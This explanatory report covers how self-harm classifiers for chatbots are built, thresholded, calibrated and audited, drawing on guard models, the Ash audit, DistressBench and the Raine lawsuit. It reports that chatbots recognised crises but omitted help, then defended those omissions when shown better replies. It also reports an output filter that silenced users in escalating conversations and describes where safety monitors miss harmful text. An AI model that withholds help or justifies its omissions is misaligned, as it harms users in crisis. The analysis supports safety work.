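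Using a large language model also takes more computing power. Llama Guard has seven billion weights, more than 20 times as many as GLiGuard, and a model that writes its verdict needs another pass for every token. The length of the verdict can affect speed more than the size of the model does. Zaratiana and colleagues found that Google's ShieldGemma, with 27 billion weights, took only 85 milliseconds on short texts because it writes a single "Yes" or "No", while Qwen3Guard, with eight billion weights, took 426. A larger model isn't necessarily more accurate. ShieldGemma's average F1 on replies was 66.5, well below the scores of GLiGuard and Qwen3Guard, possibly because its categories fit the tests less well.

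### A middle label for disputed text

Qwen3Guard also writes its verdict, but the verdict can be "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". The "controversial" label is for text whose harmfulness depends on the context or on whose rules apply. Developers can treat this text as safe or unsafe, depending on how strict they want to be. This could suit self-harm, where definitions differ in how they treat fiction and recovery accounts.

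Qwen had few examples of controversial text, so the team created the label from the effect of the training mix:

1. The team split its training data into two halves.
2. On each half, it trained a strict model and a loose one, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples.
3. Each pair of models labelled the half that it hadn't trained on.
4. Texts on which the strict and loose models disagreed became "controversial".

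(Qwen's report gives the extra safe examples to the strict model. This contradicts its own finding that safe examples make a model more permissive, and is probably a slip.)

If one mix doubles the weight of harmful examples and the other halves it, the formula for class weights implies that the two models will disagree about texts whose ideal score would otherwise be between 0.33 and 0.67. That range would include the ambiguous replies in the table, at 0.46, but narrowly exclude the indirect encouragement, at 0.30, which both models would classify as safe. The middle label identifies texts near the boundary that the training labels imply, so it doesn't correct for kinds of harm that those labels consistently miss. Qwen's actual proportions may have produced a wider or narrower range.

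The middle label, "controversial", helped most where a test set's rules differed from Qwen's. On the prompts in OpenAI's 2022 test set, the four-billion-weight Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 70.2 without the label. With it, F1 rose to 80.2 when controversial text counted as safe and fell to 67.9 when it counted as unsafe. The gains on chatbot replies were smaller. On BeaverTails, for example, F1 rose from 86.0 to 86.6 in the stricter mode, which counts controversial text as unsafe. Qwen's headline averages use whichever mode did better on each test set, so a developer who has to choose one in advance should expect somewhat lower scores.

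Qwen also tried to remove wrong labels. It split the data in half again, trained a larger model on one half, and used it to correct the labels in the other. The average F1 on replies rose by 0.5 points in strict mode and 0.76 in loose mode. Consistent mistakes would probably survive this process, as with OpenAI's similar check, and most of Qwen's labels had come from votes among its own language models.

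A separate version, Qwen3Guard-Stream, has a head that judges each token as the chatbot produces it. An application that displays replies word by word could therefore stop a harmful one partway through. Qwen describes the loss of accuracy as modest. But a reply that gives self-harm advice may begin like a sympathetic one, so the user could see part of it before the classifier flags it.

### Models that read a written policy

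Llama Guard can accept a new definition, but it was trained mainly on Meta's. Some newer models are trained to apply whatever policy the developer writes. One is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025 in versions with about 20 and 120 billion weights. It reads the policy and the text together, reasons in writing about how the policy applies to the text, and then gives a label. A developer who wants to treat two kinds of harm-reduction advice differently can add a sentence to the policy and test it the same day, without relabelling anything.

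OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which the model had to apply several policies to each text and was scored correct only if it got all of them right. The larger version succeeded on 46.3% of texts and the smaller on 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. These figures are low partly because of the scoring. A model that judged each of ten policies correctly 93% of the time would get all ten right on only 48% of texts if its mistakes were independent.

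On OpenAI's 2022 test set, both versions had an F1 of 82.9%, slightly above Qwen3Guard's best result of 81.3%. But OpenAI wrote the taxonomy behind that test set, and the prompt contained its internal policies, so another company's policy might work less well.

The report also measures how often gpt-oss-safeguard avoided unsafe replies when OpenAI used it as a chatbot, a use the company advises against. On one set of difficult conversations, the versions scored 0.831 and 0.860 for self-harm instructions. These scores don't show how well the model recognises such instructions in another chatbot's reply.

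OpenAI acknowledges that gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and expensive to run, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model when a subject is too subtle for small classifiers, when a developer has too few examples to train one, or when a good explanation matters more than speed. Self-harm advice often meets the first two conditions. A written policy also partly avoids the annotators' blind spot, because the developer can describe indirect encouragement instead of collecting thousands of correct labels for it. But the model may still misapply that description, as a language model did with the clinicians' clear rules about crisis resources.

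NVIDIA has tried to offer the same flexibility with less computation. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with four billion weights that reads text and images and accepts a custom policy. The developer can ask for an immediate verdict or for written reasoning first. The team trained the model for five epochs with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. For a layer with 2,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs, the team's settings would train 32,000 weights instead of four million.

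The model took an average of 33 milliseconds on texts with custom policies when it did not write out its reasoning. Its average F1 on three standard sets of chatbot replies was 0.83, compared with 0.86 for Qwen3Guard, so the flexibility and the ability to read images came with a small loss of accuracy on ordinary text.

Written reasoning takes longer and didn't reliably improve the verdicts. The average F1 on custom policies was 0.85 with or without it. Reasoning raised F1 from 0.72 to 0.83 for a policy about games, but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 for one about films and from 0.91 to 0.86 for a set of general safety policies. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend the immediate verdict where speed matters and see the reasoning mainly as a record for human reviewers. A developer considering written reasoning for a self-harm classifier should first test whether it helps with that policy.

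Developers can also combine designs. OpenAI uses small classifiers to decide which texts to send to Safety Reasoner, an internal version of its policy-reading model. In some cases, Safety Reasoner runs while the user is already reading the reply, and OpenAI intervenes afterwards if necessary. This keeps costs and delays down, but the larger model can't catch anything the first classifier doesn't forward. If the classifier forwards 80% of self-harm advice and the larger model recognises 95% of what it receives, the two together catch 76%. The classifier would miss much of the indirect encouragement that annotators had labelled harmless, which a model with a well-written policy might have recognised. For self-harm, the first classifier therefore needs a low threshold, even if most of the texts it forwards turn out to be harmless.

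## Error rates, thresholds and what follows a flag

A low threshold catches more self-harm advice but also produces more false flags, which a person or another program has to deal with. Self-harm advice is so rare in ordinary traffic that even an accurate classifier raises far more false flags than correct ones.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose 0.04% of a million chatbot replies contain self-harm advice, the share Markov and colleagues found for self-harm in user prompts. The classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

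- Of the 400 harmful replies, it flags 360 and misses 40.
- Of the 999,600 harmless replies, it flags 9,996.
- Its precision is 360 / (360 + 9,996), or about 3.5%.

There are about 28 false flags for every correct one. Catching all 400 harmful replies would only raise precision to 3.8%. The false positive rate matters much more. Cutting it to 0.1% without losing recall would leave about 1,000 false flags and raise precision to 26%. At 0.01%, precision would be 78%.

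The same calculation is easier to follow in odds:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × (recall / false positive rate)

Before the flag, the odds that a reply is harmful are 400 to 999,600, or 1 to 2,499. The flag multiplies them by 0.90 / 0.01 = 90, which gives about 1 to 28. A flag is strong evidence, but harmful replies are so rare that most flagged replies are still harmless. For half of the flags to be right, recall would have to be 2,499 times the false positive rate. At 90% recall, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than 0.036% of harmless replies.

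Precision on a test set can therefore be misleading. The 100 invented replies at the start of this report had a base rate of 10%, and the classifier's precision was 67%. With the same recall and false positive rate, its precision at a base rate of 0.04% would be 0.7%. Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on the base rate, because recall is measured only on harmful texts and the false positive rate only on harmless ones, but both can change if the new texts are of a different kind.

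Precision also falls as the chatbot improves. If better training made harmful replies ten times rarer, the precision of the classifier in the example would fall from 3.5% to about 0.4%, even though the classifier hadn't changed.

### Trading one error for the other

The developer can't choose recall and the false positive rate separately, because both depend on the threshold. The table continues the example with invented but plausible rates for four thresholds.

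| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Missed | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97% | 4% | 12 | 39,984 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 1% | 40 | 9,996 | 3.5% |
| 0.8 | 75% | 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 | 23% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 0.01% | 200 | 100 | 67% |

Each step down the table removes false flags but adds missed replies, and each step removes fewer false flags per additional miss than the one before. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 removes about 1,070 false flags for each additional miss. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 removes 150, and the last step removes only 9.

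Where to stop depends on how bad each error is. Suppose a missed reply costs M, a false flag costs F, and a reply has probability p of being harmful. Letting the reply through has an expected cost of pM, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Flagging is the better choice when

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false flag, the threshold should be 0.01. A threshold of 0.5 would be right only if the two errors were equally bad, which few people would accept for self-harm advice. Nobody can measure exactly how much worse a miss is, but a developer who sets the threshold this way at least has to state an estimate.

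Staff time is often the first limit on the choice of threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier in the table raises 10,356 flags per million replies. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each, that is 345 hours of reading to find 360 harmful replies. A team with time for only 1,300 flags would have to use a threshold of 0.8 and miss 100 harmful replies.

### When a score can be read as a probability

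The formula for the threshold works only if the classifier's scores are calibrated, meaning that about 1% of replies scoring 0.01 are harmful. The classifier in the table isn't calibrated for its traffic. If it were, at least half of the replies scoring above 0.5 would be harmful, but only 3.5% are.

Scores run too high like this when harmful texts are more common in the training data than in traffic. If the harmful texts in the two places are otherwise alike, and the harmless ones too, the developer can correct the scores:

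corrected odds = odds from the score × (odds in traffic / odds in training)

Suppose 20% of the training texts were harmful, so the training odds were 1 to 4. With traffic odds of 1 to 2,499, the correction multiplies the odds by 0.0016. A score of 0.5 then becomes 0.16%, 0.9 becomes 1.4%, 0.99 becomes 14% and 0.999 becomes 62%. Only scores very close to 1 still suggest that a reply is more likely harmful than not.

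To check the result, the developer groups replies by score, has people label some from each group, and compares each group's share of harmful labels with its average score. This takes a fair number of labels. If 90% of the replies in a group are harmful, a sample of 100 could easily show anything from 84% to 96%.

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated and still fail to separate harmful replies from harmless ones. In the example, this would be true of one that gave every reply a score of 0.0004. The correction above also keeps the replies in the same order, so any harmless reply that scored higher than a harmful one still does.

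### One number for all thresholds

AUPRC measures that order. To calculate it, a program sorts the test texts from highest score to lowest, then goes down the list and records the precision at each harmful text. Averaging these values is a common way to compute the area under the precision-recall curve.

Suppose a classifier ranks ten texts by score, and the three harmful ones come first, third and sixth. Precision is 1/1 at the first harmful text, 2/3 at the second and 3/6 at the third, so the AUPRC is about 0.72. Now suppose there are ten copies of each harmless text, all with the same score. The harmful texts move to places 1, 12 and 33, precision becomes 1/1, 2/12 and 3/33, and the AUPRC drops to 0.42. The classifier and the chance that a harmful text outranks a harmless one are the same as before, so the drop is due only to the base rate, which fell from 30% to about 4%.

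AUPRC figures from datasets with different base rates therefore shouldn't be compared. In its document of June 2026, OpenAI reports 0.841 for its moderation model on the general self-harm category, besides the 0.826 for intent and 0.673 for instructions. Instructions have the second lowest figure of all 13 categories, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of harmful texts in each, so readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from different base rates.

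The figures are also older than the document. They come from tests OpenAI ran on public data when it released the model in September 2024. They cover only text, although the self-harm categories also accept images. To choose a threshold, a developer needs precision and recall at particular scores, preferably measured on their own traffic, and the document gives neither.

### An audit of real conversations

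Few companies have published error rates from their own traffic. One exception is Stamatis and colleagues' audit of the mental-health chatbot Ash. The audit concerns users at risk rather than self-harm advice, but it usefully shows how rare cases, thresholds and a second safeguard work together.

Ash's classifier has two stages. A fast model flags any message that might be relevant, and a slower language model then confirms or rejects the flag. In a search for cases that this system missed, a language-model judge picked out conversations for clinicians to read. The table breaks down this search by month.

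| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Those the classifier had flagged too | 300 | 156 |
| Those the clinicians read | 276 | 68 |
| Those where they confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed cases without crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The classifier missed all 80 confirmed cases, including one that involved a user's private code for self-harm. In 77 of them, the chatbot still gave the user crisis resources. The other three concerned self-injury. In one, the user's wording was ambiguous. In another, the chatbot got the user to promise to contact somebody but gave no hotline number. In the third, it calmed the user down without mentioning any resources, though it had given some a week earlier.

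The judge's flagging rule became stricter between September and December because the September rule produced more false flags than the clinicians could keep up with. The clinicians confirmed a risk in 16% of the conversations they read in September and 51% in December, though the two months had different conversations. These figures illustrate the trade-off in the table above with real data. The stricter rule would have caught all three of September's failures, since the judge had flagged each of them in at least three runs, but the researchers don't report how many of the other 42 September cases it would have missed.

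These figures aren't enough to calculate the classifier's recall, because clinicians didn't review the conversations it had flagged. Even if all 456 of those flags were correct, the classifier would have found 456 of 536 cases, or 85%, among the conversations the judge flagged. If half were false alarms, the share would be 74%. Both estimates leave out any cases the judge missed.

Stamatis and colleagues put the failure rate of the whole system at 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged, many of which contained no risk. Clinicians confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed, and the chatbot also failed in 3 of them, or nearly 4%. Both figures are correct, but the second is more relevant to a user at risk.

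The random sample of 600 conversations avoids this problem because clinicians read all of them without seeing the judge's or the classifier's results. The judge flagged the six real cases and five conversations with no risk, for a precision of 54.5%. With so few flags, its true precision could be anywhere from about 23% to 83%, and its true recall from 54% to 100%.

The chatbot gave resources in all six cases, from which the researchers conclude that the system fails in at most 0.5% of conversations. But only 1% of the conversations involved a risk, so failing in 0.5% of all conversations would mean failing in half of those that did. Six successes can't rule out a failure rate of nearly half in those conversations.

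Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and the company partly funded a fifth. The sample included only users who had agreed to share their data for research, and they may write differently from those who hadn't. The audit is still useful because it discloses more about missed cases than most vendors' reports do, but an outside team should repeat it.

### What a flag can trigger

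The right threshold depends on the action behind it, because a false flag costs more in some cases than in others.

| Action | What a false flag does |
|---|---|
| Show a crisis banner | The user sees a helpline number they didn't need |
| Give a safer reply | The user gets a more guarded answer than the conversation called for |
| Block the reply | The user loses an answer, perhaps a supportive one |
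| Send the conversation to a reviewer | A stranger reads something private, and staff time goes to waste |
| Alert a person the user has chosen | A friend or relative is alarmed, and the user may stop confiding in anyone |

A developer can use a single score to trigger several of these actions at different thresholds. With calibrated scores, for example, the system might show a banner above 0.01, replace the reply above 0.1 and send it to a person for review above 0.5. These numbers are illustrative, and the threshold formula would give different ones depending on how much weight the developer gives each kind of error.

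The banner is the easiest action to justify at a low threshold because it offers help while letting the user keep talking, as Anthropic's banner on Claude.ai also does. In Ash, the classifier alone triggers the banner, so the chatbot can continue a normal conversation about a user's suicide attempt from years ago while crisis resources appear in the app.

After a confirmed flag in Ash, the system also monitors the chatbot's output more closely for up to five turns, or until the session ends. This makes sense because the base rate of risk is much higher in a flagged conversation than in ordinary traffic, so a lower threshold produces fewer false flags there than it would elsewhere.

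Blocking needs more care because it can leave the user with no reply. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 chatbot models on simulated crises, and one model's output filter did this in 34.2% of the conversations with a pattern of escalation but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. The filter was apparently reacting more to agitation than to danger. A test that counts only harmful replies would record each of these silences as a success. Developers should therefore always replace a blocked reply with another response, and should check which kinds of conversation trigger the block.

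### Review by people and Trusted Contact

OpenAI's Trusted Contact takes the most intrusive of these actions, so several checks come first. An adult user names another adult, who has a week to accept. If ChatGPT detects a serious risk, it first tells the user that it may notify the contact, encourages the user to reach out to that person, and suggests how to start the conversation. The contact gets an email, text or app alert only if OpenAI's reviewers then agree that the risk is serious. According to Engadget, the contact learns that the user has discussed suicide but doesn't see any of the conversation.

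The human review is there because the base rate is low. About one in 800 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users express suicidal thoughts. Imagine a classifier that judged each user once a week with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. If 1% of all users had named a contact, the classifier would flag about 89,000 of them to the team each week, and 80,000 of those flags would be false. A small team that hopes to finish each review within an hour couldn't handle that many, so the threshold for this action must be far stricter, or the system must combine several signs of risk.

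A stricter threshold misses more cases, but even more are missed because users must set the feature up beforehand. When NPR checked in September 2026, ChatGPT hadn't mentioned the feature to a new user or to several existing ones. When reporters asked about it by voice, ChatGPT at first suggested that they were thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers, and said that the feature doesn't yet work in voice conversations. If 5% of users at serious risk had named a contact, even perfect detection would reach only that 5%.

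The clinicians NPR interviewed saw some value in the feature. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention organisation, said that people in her support groups had asked for a contact they could choose in advance, while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, said that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, so they may not want to name anybody. She would like to see research on the feature's effects before concluding that it saves lives.

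### Flags without an intervention

The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death concerns flags that allegedly led to no action. In their *First Amended Complaint*, his parents claim that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image he sent. They allege that it flagged 377 messages, that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, and that 23 messages scored above 90%. They say the system never stopped a conversation, even though ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted text. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their argument that OpenAI could also have redirected him to safety resources or sent his messages to human reviewers.

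If the figures are right, the threshold wasn't the main problem. Only 181 of the 377 flagged messages scored above 50%, and a threshold of 90% would still have left 23 flags.

A pattern of flags over time can be stronger evidence of risk than any one message. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and a user who isn't at risk sends 100 of them in a week. If the errors are independent, the chance of five or more false flags is about 0.3%. A user at risk who sends 20 messages that deserve a flag has a 99% chance of getting at least five, even if the classifier's recall is only 50%. Counting flags can therefore be a good way to identify users at risk, even with a classifier that is mediocre on single messages. In practice the errors aren't independent. A novelist working on a chapter about suicide may set off the classifier all week, which is a good reason to have a person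 review repeated flags before anyone takes drastic action.

The complaint also alleges the opposite failure. It says the last image Raine uploaded, on the day he died, scored 0% for self-harm. No threshold above zero would have flagged that image, but a system that took the earlier conversations into account might have.

His parents also cite OpenAI's documentation for the claim that its moderation service detects self-harm content with "up to 99.8% accuracy". If accuracy here means the share of all texts that the service classifies correctly, the claim is weak. At a base rate of 0.04%, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.96% accurate.

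In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Raine's death and told the court that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used the chatbot, Bloomberg Law reported. The company also argues that he repeatedly bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards, according to Storyboard18. In a blog post quoted by LexisNexis, OpenAI said that the original complaint had used selective portions of the chats and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal. Outsiders therefore can't compare the alleged flags with the messages.

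The two accounts are partly compatible. It is possible both that ChatGPT urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times, as OpenAI says, and that no flag led to anything beyond another such message. The dispute is partly about whether repeating this advice counts as intervening.

Another family has since made a similar claim. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that the boy asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before he died in April 2026. His parents allege that OpenAI could flag dangerous conversations but didn't warn them. Trusted Contact wouldn't have helped him, since it started the following month and is only for adults.

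### Recognising distress without acting on it

A chatbot can also recognise a crisis by itself and still leave out the help the user needs. Rein and colleagues tested for this with 718 simulated conversations, in which clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. Each conversation has its own list of things a good reply should do, such as naming a particular crisis service, and three language models judge whether a reply does them. The researchers found that the models' judgements agreed well with those of clinicians.

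In 36,337 of the scored conversations, the chatbot met every criterion for recognising the crisis. In 12,824 of those, or 35.3%, it then failed at least one criterion for directing the user to help. This failure rate was 15.9% for the best model and 69.6% for the worst.

Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the failed conversations and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help and 77% named a crisis line or an emergency service. Most failures were incomplete or too general. Only 5.5% offered no route at all, which would be about 2% of the conversations where the chatbot had recognised the crisis. In another 12.5% of the failures, the chatbot had given the route earlier in the conversation but left it out of its last reply. Nix (2026) reported the study for TIME in October, in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*. The article's summary overstates the evidence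 by saying that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources.

Better detection would do little about this, because the chatbots had already detected the crisis. The researchers showed 22 of the models their own failed replies next to replies that met the criterion. The models could usually pick the reply that met the criterion when told what it was, but mostly chose their own when asked only which reply was better. In about 39% of the cases involving resources, their answers defended leaving the resource out. The omission may sometimes be right, since a helpline number in every message can seem dismissive, and Rein and colleagues leave that question to clinicians.

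A classifier that triggers a banner with a phone number could close much of the gap, because the number would appear whether or not the chatbot judged it part of a good reply. The banner couldn't replace the rest of a good response, such as calming the situation down, for which the median model met only 46% of the criteria.

The study is limited to English conversations that assume American crisis services. Longer replies tend to score higher, partly because they have more room to meet the criteria. The researchers found only weak evidence that the overall score matches clinicians' general impression of a reply.

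### Passing uncertain cases to a clinician

The system can decide only the clear cases automatically and send uncertain ones to a human reviewer. The simplest version uses two thresholds. With calibrated scores, it might treat replies scoring below 0.01 as safe, block those above 0.8, and send the rest to the reviewer.

*Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Karnam and Joshi, 2026) proposes a more elaborate version for hospitals and other health services. Three language models review a text in sequence, in roles modelled on a frontline counsellor, a clinical supervisor and a compliance officer. Each can label the text "safe" or "unsafe", which ends the process, or "escalate", which passes it on. If all three escalate, a clinician decides.

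The system measures uncertainty by asking the same question many times:

1. It calls the language model repeatedly on the same text and records how often each of the three labels comes up.
2. After each round, it calculates a margin of error for each label's share, which shrinks as the answers accumulate.
3. It drops a label once even the most optimistic estimate for it is below the most pessimistic estimate for the leader.
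4. If one label is left, that is the result. If the system reaches its limit on calls first, it escalates.

More ambiguous texts need more calls. When the most common label leads the next by 50 percentage points, the theory predicts about 90 calls for a single reviewer. That could be acceptable for a hospital's intake messages, but it would be far too slow and expensive for every reply from a popular chatbot.

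Karnam and Joshi tested the system on 161 chatbot replies about suicide and self-harm. Its false positive rate was 9.5%, compared with 15.9% for a single call to one reviewer, and it missed a similar share of unsafe texts. The dataset is small, so the difference could be a handful of replies. For example, six and ten false flags among 63 safe replies would give these rates. The error rates also exclude texts that the system escalated, so a system can lower them by escalating hard cases. They mean little without the number of cases sent to a clinician.

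Even the lower false positive rate, 9.5%, would be unusable on ordinary traffic, because it would produce about 95,000 false flags per million replies. A system like this belongs after a classifier that needs less compute and has already removed nearly all of the harmless text, as in Ash's two stages. Suppose the first stage has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, and the second confirms 90% of the harmful replies it receives and 5% of the harmless ones. Of the 400 harmful replies in a million, 342 would remain flagged, along with about 500 harmless ones. Precision would be 41%, more than ten times that of the single classifier at the start of this section, with 18 fewer correct flags. The 5% is probably optimistic, because harmless replies that one model has wrongly flagged are more likely to be wrongly flagged by another.

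Karnam and Joshi prove that, with high probability, their system either returns the label that the language model would give most often or escalates. This is a narrower guarantee than their description of the method as one that never confidently commits to a wrong label. If the model nearly always labels a certain kind of indirect encouragement "safe", the repeated answers will agree, the margin of error will shrink, and the text will never reach a clinician. Asking the model again measures its consistency, which can't distinguish a consistent mistake from a correct answer. To find those mistakes, clinicians also have to read a random sample of the texts that the system labelled without escalating, as they did with the 600 conversations from Ash.

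## Ambiguous and indirect text

A classifier may give a harmful reply the same low score every time for several reasons, each of which needs a different remedy. The reply may lack the words that the classifier relies on. Annotators may have missed the meaning of similar replies, so the classifier learned to pass them. Or the reply alone may not contain enough information for anyone to judge it.

| Cause | Example | What can help |
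|---|---|---|
| Reliance on surface words | The classifier flags a refusal because it mentions suicide | More training examples that use the same words harmlessly |
| Meaning that annotators missed | Annotators labelled gentle encouragement harmless | Clearer instructions and annotators who recognise it |
| Missing information | A factual answer is dangerous only because of what the user said earlier | Showing the earlier messages to both annotators and classifier |

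To find the cause of an error, a developer can show a clinician exactly the same text the classifier received. If the clinician can't judge the reply without the rest of the conversation, the input lacks necessary context. If the clinician judges it correctly but the project's annotators don't, the labels are wrong. If only the classifier gets it wrong, it probably needs more training examples of that kind.

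### Reliance on surface words

A high score can depend on very few words. Markov and colleagues deleted tokens from training texts for OpenAI's 2022 model and found that, on average, a fragment of 16 characters, or about three words, was enough to keep a text's score high. They checked these fragments against other companies' moderation tools and keyword lists, and inferred that about 97% were truly unsafe.

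The 97% figure shows that the model's high scores usually depended on words connected with harm rather than on incidental formatting, but not that the model could tell how those words were being used. A keyword list would also count the fragment "suicide" as unsafe, whether it came from a message encouraging suicide or from a prevention leaflet.

The probe also started only from texts that the model already scored highly. A classifier that reacted only to a dozen alarming words would do perfectly on this probe, because every fragment would contain one of them, but it would also flag every harmless text that contained one. To detect that fault, a developer needs pairs of harmful and harmless texts that share their key words. The figure covers all of OpenAI's categories together, so the share for self-harm could be higher or lower.

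In the other 3% of fragments, full stops sometimes contributed to the score, and the model handled misspelled or spaced-out words badly. People testing the model by hand also found that a "#" raised its score for hate speech, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. A self-harm classifier trained on forum posts could likewise raise its score for features of forum writing. Markov and colleagues added synthetic examples and changed the mix of sources in the training data, which partly fixed the problem.

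Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues, in *Triaging Casual From Critical* (2026), tested more directly how much a classifier depends on keywords. They trained several models on private Instagram messages donated by 151 young people in the United States, aged 13 to 21. The best model, a small encoder called DistilBERT, classified messages by whether they mentioned self-harm or suicide with 99% accuracy. When the researchers removed keywords associated with the subject, accuracy was 88%.

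Without the keywords, the error rate rose from 1% to 12%, although the researchers describe the high accuracy as "maintained". Recall fell slightly, from 98% to 95%, while precision fell from 99% to 80%, so the model still found most of the relevant messages but raised many more false alarms. The remaining words therefore carried a good deal of information, though less than the headline figure of 99% suggests. That figure may itself overstate the model's performance, because the researchers had used a list of keywords to help select the messages about self-harm.

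### False flags on prevention, recovery and role-play

A classifier that relies on keywords is most likely to wrongly flag refusals, prevention leaflets and recovery accounts. Suppose a phrase about suicide appears in 80 harmful training texts and 20 harmless ones. A classifier that relies on the phrase alone will learn to give texts containing it a score of 0.8. In the chatbot's traffic, the same phrase might appear in 10 harmful replies and 990 refusals, so 99% of the resulting flags would be wrong.

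The developer could add 300 refusals and leaflets containing the phrase to the training data. Of the 400 texts with the phrase, 80 would then be harmful, and the score based on the phrase alone would fall to 0.2. A classifier that relied only on the phrase would now miss all the harmful texts instead. The extra examples help because they make the phrase a poor guide to the label, so training can reduce the loss further only by using the rest of the text. They need to resemble the harmful texts in length and style, or the classifier may learn to recognise leaflets by their layout.

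Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026), in *AICompanionBench*, give an idea of how much false flags vary between models. They collected 2,123 conversations that users of the companion chatbot Replika had posted on Reddit. They gave 20 general language models the same written definitions and asked each to put every conversation into one of nine categories, including one for self-harm and suicide and one for no harm.

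The models' false positive rates on the 465 harmless conversations ranged from 3% to 90%. For self-harm, 17 of the 20 models had precision below 80%. Several models labelled a harmless role-played story about a kidnapping as physical aggression. A story in which a character hurts themselves could cause the same mistake.

The model with the lowest false positive rate, a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, also had the best precision on self-harm, at 93%. But it classified only 53% of all conversations correctly, so it probably avoided false flags by missing many harmful conversations. Mistral Medium 3, at the other extreme, never labeled a harmful conversation harmless, but it flagged 417 of the 465 harmless conversations.

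These rates are much higher than a developer should expect on ordinary traffic. Ren and colleagues kept only conversations that at least four of six screening models had called unsafe, so several models had already misclassified every harmless conversation in the collection. The definitions also caused some errors, because the category for physical aggression includes injury to oneself. A model that had to choose a single category could reasonably have chosen either physical aggression or self-harm for some conversations. One annotator labeled the conversations and revised the labels after seeing the models' predictions, which probably made the models look better than they were.

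A second check can remove some false flags. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* describes a system from Sword Health in which a small classifier flags users' messages and a larger language model reviews each flag. The larger model looks for metaphor and exaggeration, past events with no sign of current risk, academic discussion, and conversations about safety planning. On Reddit posts, the two stages together had a recall of 88% and wrongly flagged 6% of harmless posts. On single prompts written by people, they had the same recall and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless prompts. The researchers report that the second check reduced false flags on both sets.

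Neither study gives a separate false positive rate for prevention or recovery text. The overall rate can be low even when the rate for these texts is high, because they make up a small part of most test sets. If refusals are 1% of harmless replies and the classifier flags half of them, they add 0.5 percentage points to the overall rate. Developers should therefore test refusals, helpline messages and recovery accounts separately.

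### Meaning that annotators miss

Adding harmless examples doesn't help if the labels themselves are wrong. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) looked at how often people would change existing labels on difficult prompts. They gave 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, to six students trained in language processing. For each prompt, a student wrote one sentence about what the user was trying to achieve and then judged whether the prompt was harmful, without seeing the original label. The researchers call the resulting dataset AIMS.

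The students' labels differed from the original ones for 27.5% of the prompts. They changed 15.2% of all prompts from safe to harmful, and 12.3% from harmful to safe. The change from safe to harmful affected 18.7% of prompts written to disguise their purpose, compared with 7.0% of other prompts. Ferrao and colleagues suggest that a disguise misleads automatic labelling more than it misleads people.

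The 27.5% comes from prompts the researchers chose because they were hard, so it isn't an error rate for the whole of WildGuardMix. They trained three small classifiers on part of the dataset and kept prompts from the rest whose average score was between 0.35 and 0.65. Their appendix also describes the prompts as ones that a strong guard model had got wrong, which is a different criterion. A high rate of disagreement is likely on prompts chosen by either criterion.

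Some of the changes probably weren't corrections either. When several students labelled the same prompt, their kappa was 0.55. If about half of the labels were "harmful", this means that two students disagreed with each other on about 22% of prompts, nearly as often as they disagreed with the original labels.

The new labels still produced a slightly better classifier. Ferrao and colleagues trained the same model on the same prompts with each set of labels. Its average F1 on other safety datasets was 0.800 with the original labels and 0.811 with the students' labels. Also training the model to state the user's intent raised F1 to 0.822.

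In a separate experiment, a model that received a reward during training whenever its label was right reached an average F1 of 0.818. When the reward also depended on whether the model had described the user's intent faithfully, the average F1 was 0.836. Another language model judged whether each description was faithful, and its judgments matched an expert's in 74 of 100 cases, so the reward was rather noisy.

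The gain was uneven across test sets. F1 rose from 0.904 to 0.958 on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, and from 0.685 to 0.743 on a set of real users' prompts, but it fell on two of the other three sets. Stating the intent seems to help most where alarming words are misleading. Ferrao and colleagues also found a few cases in which a simpler version of their classifier described a user's harmless goal correctly but still labeled the prompt harmful. Training therefore has to teach a classifier both to identify the user's goal and to connect it to the label.

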